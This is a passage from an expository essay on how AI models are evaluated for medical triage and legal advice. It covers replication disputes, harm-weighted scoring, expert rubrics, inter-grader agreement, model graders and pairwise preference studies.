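The graders gave a C to every free-text answer that counted as under-triage. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. For asthma without measurements, they advised the patient to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

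The scale has no level for "today" between "within 24–48 hours" (C) and "now" (D). The graders also had to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient got worse. They therefore often scored the response as C, although a patient who followed it might be in an emergency department within the hour. When the models had to answer the same ketoacidosis message with a letter, they chose D every time.

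Conditional advice of this kind was common. By a rough keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers recommended more urgent care depending on something the patient had to check or watch for, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real conversation, the patient would reply and the advice might change, but the test scored the first message as if it were the final decision.

The models may also have given different advice in different formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new reply for each format, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the advice and how much from the scoring. Neither format is reliably fairer. In the first study, requiring a letter as the answer hid good advice about asthma, and in the second it turned conditional advice about ketoacidosis into the "right" answer.

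### What remains of each side's claim

The difference between the original 52% and the replication's 17% doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away, because the 17% comes from other models and only the baseline variation. On the same four baseline vignettes, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one, or 25%. Even 25% makes it look better than it was, because in the asthma vignette without measurements, it got only the baseline right out of 16 variations.

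At least one other model also failed under the original rules. In a smaller test that used all 16 variations of the two emergencies without measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care only seven times for asthma and nine times for ketoacidosis, while GPT-5.2 recommended it every time. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the 960 original prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, sent 68.0% of the stay-at-home patients to a doctor, and showed no effect from a relative's reassurance. This suggests that the prompt alone doesn't explain the 52%, since OpenEvidence received the same prompts and did better.

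ChatGPT Health's explanations also count against the format argument. It had up to 150 words to explain each letter, and in the asthma replies it often told patients that the attack didn't look immediately life-threatening, while choosing a letter that meant less urgent care. In the first Macquarie study, by contrast, three models recommended emergency care once they could write freely.

It is less clear whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department at all. The three physicians who set the levels agreed closely (0.90 after correcting for chance), but all were authors of the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. The physician who audited the Macquarie results didn't think D was the only defensible answer for the asthma vignettes. In a follow-up on 15 disputed replies, the level that physician chose fell within the original answer key only six times. The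 follow-up involved one physician and a sample chosen to be difficult, but 28 of the 33 missed emergencies were asthma replies, so the headline result depends largely on the asthma label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the replication, but they had answered some of the same objections during peer review. They said the forced letter made scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they hadn't tried other prompts. They also maintained that the missed emergencies were "not ambiguous", and argued that real users would probably get no better results because they give less complete information. The Macquarie rewrites kept every fact, so they don't settle this last point. In a trial that Riddle describes, however, members of the public didn't know what to tell the chatbot.

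The original study gives good evidence that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, was often too slow to send one kind of asthma patient to an emergency department, at least by the researchers' standard. It doesn't support a general rate of missed emergencies. The replication strongly suggests that the answer format can change such a rate substantially, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the broader claim that natural interaction restores performance. The dispute barely affects another finding, about a banner linking users to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette had no test results and in none when it included normal results.

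Both sets of results are also becoming outdated. OpenAI rolled out a new version, Health in ChatGPT, in July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). A better test of this version would let it ask questions and give it prewritten answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, before scoring its advice.

### Why errors need weights

Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a needless appointment as one error each. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot, of whom ten have an emergency and 600 could stay at home. At the rates in the *Nature Medicine* study, the chatbot would miss about five emergencies and send about 390 of the 600 to a doctor unnecessarily. A more cautious chatbot that missed no emergencies but sent all 600 to a doctor would make about 200 more errors, and so would have lower accuracy.

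If a missed emergency is as bad as 100 needless appointments, the first chatbot does 5 × 100 + 390 = 890 units of harm and the cautious one does 600. If a missed emergency is as bad as 20 needless appointments, the first chatbot is the better choice, because it does 490 units of harm and the cautious one still does 600. The two do equal harm if a missed emergency is as bad as 42 needless appointments.

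Errors in the same direction also differ in severity. Telling the asthma patient to be seen within hours is much safer than telling her to wait two days, which is safer than telling her to stay at home, but a score that records only "too slow" treats all three alike.

### NOHARM

The most thorough attempt to weight medical advice by harm is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers have since updated with models from 2026. The benchmark draws on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers rebuilt 100 of these cases, ten from each of ten specialties, changing details to protect the patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

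AI models then proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, good and bad, and physicians condensed these into a list of 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and middle ratings are for actions of uncertain value. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

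Like HiL-Bench's Ask-F1, the main score combines precision and recall, but it gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for seven actions, one weighted as severe, two as moderate and four as mild, for a total weight of 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan that leaves out one action includes six of the seven (86%), but its weighted recall is 20/44 (45%) if the missing action is the severe one and 43/44 (98%) if it is a mild one.

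Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the models' ranking stayed stable when they tried nearby values. Nobody measured whether severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm, so the ranking is more meaningful than the score.

The main comparison covered 20 models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. This is a useful baseline because a patient who can't get specialist advice may end up doing nothing.

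More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions are hard for a doctor to catch because an incomplete plan can read as well as a complete one. The exam-style letter about the non-compete clause also read well despite being incomplete.

The omission figure probably overstates the danger somewhat. Wu and colleagues found that their model grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked the question. The percentages describe how the advice compares with the rubric on 100 selected cases, not how often patients come to harm. NOHARM also doesn't test whether a model would recognise an emergency or ask for a fact it needed, because the cases were mostly complex but not urgent and the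 researchers had filled in missing details.

Doctors also left out appropriate actions. In a randomised trial with 101 general physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but still scored below many of the AI systems alone. The physicians with access often omitted appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their plans or GPT-5.4's. Some may have had good reasons for a shorter plan, since a patient can only follow so much advice at once, but the rubric gave no credit for that.

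## How experts write scoring criteria and how consistently they are applied

A rubric like NOHARM's gives no credit for anything its authors left out, so how they choose the criteria is important. The obvious method is to ask experts to write down what matters, but they find much of what they know hard to state. The lawyer who found the missed renewal notice might say only that she always reads the whole file, which doesn't help anyone write a criterion.

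### Drawing out what experts know

The critical decision method draws out an expert's knowledge by going back over a real case. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders. An interviewer asks for a hard case in which the expert's experience made a difference, then goes through it with the expert several times. They first establish what happened, then the order of events and the points where the expert could have acted differently. The interviewer then asks what the expert noticed, expected and wanted at each point, and finally what a beginner would have missed. Researchers who used the method with nurses caring for premature babies collected early signs of infection, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

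When asked why she opened the supply contract, the lawyer might remember the email about a valuation and say that buyers pay for contracts. Her answer gives the rubric's author a criterion (checks that major contracts are still in force) and a reason for it. But such interviews are slow, and people sometimes invent reasons for decisions they made on instinct.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines the views of several experts. Each answers a questionnaire alone, for example by rating from 1 to 10 how much a missed renewal notice should count. A coordinator sends everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and they answer again. After two or three rounds, the answers usually move closer together. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior lawyer to contradict a senior partner. But some people move towards the middle just to finish,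 so agreement doesn't prove the group is right.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed weighting experts by their record. Each expert first answers some questions whose answers the researchers already know. For each question, she gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and a midpoint that the true value is equally likely to be above or below. On 20 such questions, she gets the top calibration score of 1 if two true values fall outside her ranges, one above and one below, and the other 18 split evenly around her midpoints. An expert whose ranges miss eight times, four in each direction, gets about 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a huge range. The expert with eight misses would have almost no influence on the combined estimate, even if she sounded confident.

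The difficulty is finding questions with known answers, since nobody can look up how much a missed notice should count. But lawyers could estimate what past disputes settled for, and doctors could estimate how many patients with certain symptoms ended up in hospital. Benchmark builders could then give the better estimators more say in rating how serious each mistake is, although people who are good at these estimates may not be better judges of seriousness.

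AI benchmarks mostly use a simpler procedure than Delphi: one expert writes the criteria and another reviews them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, came closer to Delphi. Their Chinese legal experts first agreed on shared standards for eight kinds of situation, including missing information and urgent procedural steps. Several experts then independently wrote criteria for each question, and reviewers merged the lists. The paper doesn't describe the anonymous rounds with feedback that Delphi uses. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, combined existing frameworks themselves and state that this was not a formal consensus exercise. None of the benchmark papers in this section reports interviewing experts about their own hard cases or weighting experts by their record.

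### Building and scoring a rubric

For *PRBench*, a benchmark from Scale AI, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 finance and law professionals. The professionals wrote 1,100 questions that they or their clients might really ask, with 10 to 30 criteria for grading each answer. Each criterion must cover only one point, and a grader must be able to mark it true or false from the answer alone. The expert assigns the criterion to one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then chooses a weight within that level. Across all levels, weights range from −10 to +10. A second expert reviews the work.

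A rubric of this kind for the non-compete letter might look like the one below. Letter A is the exam-style answer. Letter B finds the missed notice but adds a page on patents. Letter C is Letter A with a false assurance about the supply contract added.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the legal test for enforcing the clause | +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Applies the test to the two-year term | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
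| Points out that the file contains no renewal notice | +9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Asks why the owner wants to know now | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses words that a non-lawyer can follow | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says that the supply contract is still in force | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Discusses patent law | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 27 | 8 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 30 here:

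A = 16/30 ≈ 53%, B = 27/30 = 90%, C = 8/30 ≈ 27%

Without the penalties, A and C would tie, although C leaves the owner believing that her biggest customer is secure.

To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues also use a version of the score in which the worst possible total counts as zero. The worst total here is −11, so a blank page, which contains no errors, would score 11/41, or 27%. Percentages from rubrics with different scoring rules are therefore not comparable.

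Real rubrics can contain repetitive or debatable criteria. In one *PRBench* question, a New Hampshire lawyer's client faces a felony wiretapping charge for filming a police officer who searched the client's house without a warrant. Despite a rule against repeating criteria, four criteria, all rated critically important, reward saying in slightly different words that the officer could not expect privacy. An answer that omits this loses at least 32 points. Another criterion rates mentioning pretrial defences, such as suppressing evidence, as critically detrimental, though some defence lawyers would probably want them in the answer.

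Independent experts who checked the rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The median legal question has 17 criteria, so at that rate they would dispute about one criterion on a typical legal question.

### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this type. OpenAI built it with help from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

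Two of HealthBench's seven themes concern escalation and missing information. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that other researchers can run, lists 482 conversations about emergency referrals. These test whether a model recognises an emergency and directs the person to suitable care. Another 594 test whether it recognises that it lacks information and asks for it. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians agreed on, apply to many.

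Physicians who answered without AI scored 13%, compared with 49% for the April 2025 models. The gap probably reflects the format as much as medical ability, because 39% of the criteria measure completeness and doctors don't usually write long chat replies.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. At least three physicians reviewed each conversation, over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the conversations came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models. The scoring adjusts for length, which reduces the advantage of exhaustive answers. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while physicians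 with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The comparison disadvantages the models in one way, because OpenAI included many conversations that models had found difficult.

The original HealthBench may be losing its ability to distinguish between recent models. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran eight of them on it, found their scores too close together to be useful, and kept only the Professional version. On that version, the ten highest-ranked models in the paper's overall index all scored better on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions.

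### Scores on PRBench and ProfBench

When *PRBench* came out, the best scores across all its questions were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hard half, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. These were lower partly because Akyürek and colleagues chose the questions on which models had done worst for that half.

Scores on the legal leaderboard in Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which runs to December 2025, have changed little. GPT-5 Pro leads with 49.9, while the newer GPT-5.2 Pro has 45.4. The newer model may be worse at these questions, or it may write in a way that meets fewer of the listed criteria. Scale AI names handling uncertainty as a common weakness. This category is the part of the benchmark closest to professional judgment because it covers stating assumptions, asking follow-up questions and explaining how the answer would change with the facts.

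*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each calling for the sort of report that a professional might request from a junior colleague. The 38 experts who wrote the criteria first had to pass a test of their knowledge. This is a crude version of Cooke's idea of weighting experts by their test performance, with every weight either one or zero. The experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and had to justify every criterion. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage. GPT-5 had the highest score at publication, 65.9%.

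### When two experts grade the same answer

A carefully written criterion is useful only if graders apply it the same way. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for seeking context, the highest of any group.

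Agreement of 77.5% sounds respectable, but the physicians passed 77% of the answers, so chance alone would produce about 65%. Treating every case as having two graders, which is true of 94% of them, Cohen's kappa is roughly

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

Two experts grading *PRBench* answers agreed almost as often, 79.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.59. Their verdicts split more evenly between passes and fails, so they would have agreed by chance only about half the time.

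| Benchmark | Tasks | Weights | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (consensus criteria) | 5,000 | −10 to +10 | about 0.36 (estimated above) |
| PRBench | 1,100 | −10 to +10 | 0.59 |
| ProfBench | 80 | 1 to 4 | 0.91 |

Kappa drops when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if graders are careful, so the table exaggerates some of the differences. Still, the type of criterion probably explains a good part of them. A typical *ProfBench* criterion requires a specific statement, for example that breaking a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A grader only has to look for that statement in the report, but deciding whether a reply asked for enough context takes judgment, so graders differ. Benchmark builders can raise agreement by replacing criteria that take judgment with ones that only require finding a statement, but the test then measures less of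 what they intended.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh graders would change little. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. This is a problem for tests of judgment, which often leave out information on purpose. But the missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest could be individual physicians grading inconsistently, which the study could not measure because no physician graded the same case twice.

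### Model graders compared with experts

All three benchmarks use model graders. In a test on 101 *PRBench* tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with human experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other (80.2% and 79.6% of the time). The kappas were also close, at 0.60 and 0.59. The experts scored slightly higher on macro F1 (0.813 against 0.801), which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it fails.

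A model grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be a worse grader, because it can make the same mistake every time. GPT-4o, for example, gave all three Polish rulings nearly full marks for their use of the law. When two experts disagree, each may be harsher on some answers and more lenient on others, so their differences mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers.

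Good agreement on one task doesn't guarantee good agreement on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the published rubrics from five medical tasks. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians matched each other (67%). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the physicians' scores only 30% and 28% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three on one set of cases and the most lenient on another, so researchers can't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points.

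Buckley and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model on physicians' scores. Training on 93 scored answers from only two of the diagnostic cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. On another task, a version of the training that didn't balance common and rare scores lowered a form of kappa from 0.72 to 0.51 but barely changed raw agreement, because the grader drifted towards the most common scores. A grader trained this way also picks up the physicians' scoring habits, including any leniency.

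Changing the grader can change the results as well. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini to grade OpenAI's o1 on 250 of the HealthBench conversations that use consensus criteria, and found an error rate of 20%, compared with the 8% OpenAI had reported. The sample and settings also differed, but a gap this large is a reason not to compare scores from different graders.

### Whether graders favour their own models

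A grader that marks every model too high does less damage than one that favours a particular company's models. To measure such favouritism, Wang and colleagues had o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 write reports, which human experts marked. They then calculated how many percentage points higher each model grader marked each writer than the experts did. A grader's bias index is the gap between its highest and lowest figures.

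GPT-4.1 scored o3 5.5 points too high, Grok 4 5.0 points too high and DeepSeek R1 4.6 points too high. Because these errors are similar, its bias index is only 0.9, and the inflated scores would hardly affect the ranking. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored o3 only 0.5 points too low but DeepSeek R1 5.6 points too low, for an index of 5.1.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models favour their own family, and o3 slightly favoured its own reports. But Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 didn't favour theirs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overrated o3 by 11.5 points and DeepSeek R1 by 6.1, although it is related to neither model. Many graders may simply favour o3's writing style. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference among their three newer graders on the four medical tasks they checked.

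For *ProfBench*, Wang and colleagues chose an open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the grader and varied how long it reasoned according to the subject and the type of criterion. This lowered the bias index to 0.5, and the full test of the grader cost $0.70. They chose these settings after seeing the results on the same data, so the bias may be somewhat larger on new reports.

A benchmark can also favour a model before any grading starts. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored over 97% on it, far ahead of every other model.

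### The case for and against rubrics

Published criteria let outsiders dispute specific parts of a test's scoring, which they can't do when an expert gives only a single overall mark. For example, anyone who thinks a defence lawyer should mention suppressing evidence can find the *PRBench* criterion that penalises mentioning it, remove that criterion and recalculate the scores.

Rubrics also help locate a model's weaknesses. On one group of *PRBench* criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. A law firm that advises on tax would learn more from these scores than from the models' overall scores.

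The main objection to a rubric is that it rewards only what its writer thought of, and sometimes too easily. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case, it earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five questions about managing patients within the first 50 tokens (about 40 words). They suggest that the questions gave away key details, and that rubrics may reward good guesses over reasoning about the case.

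Quality checks can make the problem worse. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen and colleagues tested each rubric on three models of different sizes and flagged it if the scores clearly contradicted the expected order. Experts confirmed any repairs, and the team dropped questions that still didn't separate the models. This catches vague criteria, but it could also remove a question on which the largest model makes a subtle mistake that the smaller ones avoid.

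Developers can also train models to satisfy the criteria, as Harvey did with Tenet. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an ongoing version of this. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and their feedback becomes criteria that researchers use to measure and improve the models. Patients probably benefit, since OpenAI reports that a separate panel of physicians found that the newer model missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for context. But as with Tenet, the same company controls both the criteria and the training, so rising scores are weaker evidence of improvement. Scale AI keeps some *PRBench* questions private and Wang and colleagues withhold half of theirs, which prevents models from memorising those questions but not from learning what usually scores well on this type of rubric.

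Results on a fixed list of criteria can differ widely from results on new cases, as they did for emergency advice. In 2025 OpenAI reported that errors on HealthBench's consensus criteria for urgent situations had fallen from 20.6% with GPT-4o to 0.4% with GPT-5. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health usually recommended care that was too slow for the asthma patient, by the Mount Sinai researchers' standard. The models, cases and answer formats differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Experts could help narrow the gap by adding criteria after reading the models' answers. Every model would then be rescored, so that unexpected mistakes and insights could count.

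## Asking experts which of two pieces of work is better

In a pairwise comparison, experts don't have to put their standards into words. The lawyer who can't explain how she found the missed renewal notice can still say which of two letters she would rather send. But her choice doesn't come with a reason, and it may depend on something as simple as the letters' length.

### From preferences to a scale

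The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory behind such comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He observed that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving either a score. Their impression of each thing varies from one occasion to the next, so they sometimes reverse the order of two similar things. The distance between two things can therefore be estimated from how often people prefer one to the other. Thurstone used this method to measure students' views of how serious various crimes were, and educational researchers later used it to grade essays.

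In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that AI researchers now commonly use. It gives each piece of work a positive number, its strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose 30 lawyers compare memo A with memo B, and 20 prefer A. Another 30 compare B with memo C, and 20 prefer B. If C has a strength of 1, B has a strength of 2, because 2 / (2 + 1) = 20/30. A then has a strength of 4, because 4 / (4 + 2) = 20/30. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the time. Researchers can therefore rank many pieces of work without testing every pair.

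If lawyers then compared A with C and split evenly, the prediction would be wrong, and no set of strengths would fit all three results. This might happen if they cared about accuracy when comparing some memos and brevity when comparing others.

Strengths are also only relative. Doubling all three leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so three excellent memos could have the same strengths as three dreadful ones. A ranking has no pass mark unless it includes work of known quality, such as a competent professional's.

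### Comparisons against rubrics in JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* tests rubric scoring and pairwise comparison on the same legal work. Its 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, assessed AI answers to 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Each task had answers at three quality levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, a lawyer was given one answer at each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyer then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

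| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often a single judgment favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly as intended, and −1 means it is reversed. With three items and no ties, a task's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in the intended order lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

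The correlations also make the gap look larger than it is for a single judgment, because they pool many lawyers' choices. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each is right 54% of the time. Russell Yang, who presented *JudgmentBench* at Snorkel AI in June 2026, pointed out that even lawyers who were right 51% of the time would produce a perfect correlation if there were enough of them. Pooling is useful for ranking models, but one lawyer's choice between two memos is weak evidence of which is better.

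A revised version of the paper values the lawyers' 242 hours at $48,500, down from roughly $242,000 in an earlier version. It uses a rate of $1,000 an hour for volunteers at large law firms and $125 for lawyers recruited by Snorkel AI. Those rates imply that the volunteers contributed only about 21 of the hours.

### What "better" meant

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They defined judgment as "how decisively you take positions" where the material supports them. This is only a small part of professional judgment, and none of the six qualities covers asking the client for a missing fact or referring her to a specialist.

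The test could hardly have measured whether Claude notices issues it wasn't asked about, because when a task came with documents, Claude received only the ten passages most similar to the request. If the request had been about the engineering firm's non-compete clause, Claude probably wouldn't have seen the supply contract.

The instructions also changed the length of the answers. In 99.3% of pairs, the longer answer was the one meant to be better, so always choosing the longer answer would have identified the intended winner much more often than the lawyers did. To test the effect of length, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

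The researchers separated the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q) by assuming that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so an excellent answer would win about 57% of the time against a weaker one of equal length. About two-thirds of its original advantage was associated with length. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points. The result doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them in other ways.

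Still, 57% isn't far above the 54% for rubrics. The length experiment covered only comparisons, so it is unclear how much of their advantage over rubrics would remain if all the answers were equally long.

### Whether the rubrics had a fair chance

Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics before these answers existed, to check whether a response did what the task required. In Yang's example, a task about a deposition transcript, the rubric awards points for mentioning particular phrases. Such criteria may not distinguish between three competent summaries that differ in depth. When the researchers compared excellent and intermediate answers criterion by criterion, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent answer scored higher in 14.1% and lower in 10.5%.

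When an audience member asked whether the rubrics were just not good enough, Yang replied that they were more rigorous than most, but acknowledged that a full answer would require comparing preferences with the best possible rubrics. The *JudgmentBench* paper also reports a check of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, in which 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics were therefore relevant to the differences between the answers, but could still be too coarse to detect them.

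Another limitation is that each answer was meant to be better or worse in every respect. Real memos are often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow, and rubrics might work better for these because they score each quality separately. The researchers tested this with 1,500 pairs of answers that had mixed strengths. Comparisons were still right more often than rubrics (58% against 45%), but GPT-5.4 did the grading instead of lawyers.

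### Model graders

The researchers also had eight model graders use both methods, and all eight recovered the intended order better with comparisons. For five of the graders, the table shows how often their judgments favoured the higher level.

| Grader | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
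| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 seems to be a much better judge than the lawyers, but it would get the same result if it strongly preferred long answers. It was also grading work by an earlier Claude model.

Penalties strongly affected GPT-5.4's rubric scores. On average, it gave intermediate answers 9.4 points and deducted 1.9, while it gave excellent answers 10.3 and deducted 3.0, so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. When the researchers ignored the deductions, the share of tasks on which the excellent answers scored higher rose from 37% to 83%. Longer answers have more room for errors and irrelevant material, so some of these deductions may have been deserved. If so, the intended order was partly wrong. Ignoring the deductions made little difference to how the answers compared when lawyers did the scoring.

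### LegalBench2 and disagreement between lawyers

Guha argues in *LegalBench2* (2026) that the quality of legal work is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about it. The benchmark covers areas such as litigation, legal aid and arbitration, and several attorneys compare pairs of responses to each task. Guha hopes it will open up research problems such as building a separate leaderboard for each attorney.

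A combined ranking can hide strong disagreement. Suppose six of ten lawyers choose model A's blunt letters over model B's cautious ones 80% of the time, while the other four choose B's letters 80% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons. A law firm might conclude that the models are about equally good, although every lawyer has a clear favourite.

Individual leaderboards need a lot of data from each person. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made an average of 30 comparisons each, and a win rate based on 30 comparisons has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Individual leaderboards also can't show whether a lawyer with unusual preferences has different taste or worse judgment.

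### Law professors judging each other and AI

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with those of human experts. Sixteen US professors who teach contract law from the same casebook helped create 40 questions like those that students ask after class. One was whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

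The AI answers won 75.3% of their comparisons with the professors' answers. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, and the lead was similar for questions about case facts, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy. On average, the professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning.

The professors wrote quickly, under instructions to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, as if other students were waiting. This is a fair comparison with a busy professor after class, but not with a professor's best work. In person, a professor could also ask what had confused the student. Only two of the 40 questions were labeled "false premise", meaning that the student had misunderstood the law, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI would notice such misunderstandings.

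To check whether style explained the preferences, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, including length, readability, confidence and references to legal sources. They used the differences to predict which answer would win. Length was the strongest predictor, even though the models were told to keep their answers about as long as the professors' earlier samples. Answers rated easier to read by a standard formula did slightly worse. But the AI answers won more often than their style predicted, which suggests that the professors also preferred their content.

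This is a better check than most studies include, but it covers only features that software can count. If the professors liked the AI answers for their fluency or friendly tone, the analysis might wrongly show a preference for their content.

Evidence that the professors applied a shared standard is also mixed. Salinas and colleagues report that pairs of judges who saw the same two answers agreed about 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. They compare this with the lowest agreement mathematically possible given how often Gemini won, but the agreement expected by chance is a stricter baseline. If every judge independently chose Gemini 76% of the time, two judges would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64). Only agreement on policy questions, at 77%, was clearly higher.

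The differences between the professors are more convincing. The answers they wrote had win rates against the AI models ranging from 3% to 51%, depending on the professor. If each judge had followed only personal taste, these differences would mostly have cancelled out, although a shared preference for longer answers could explain some of them.

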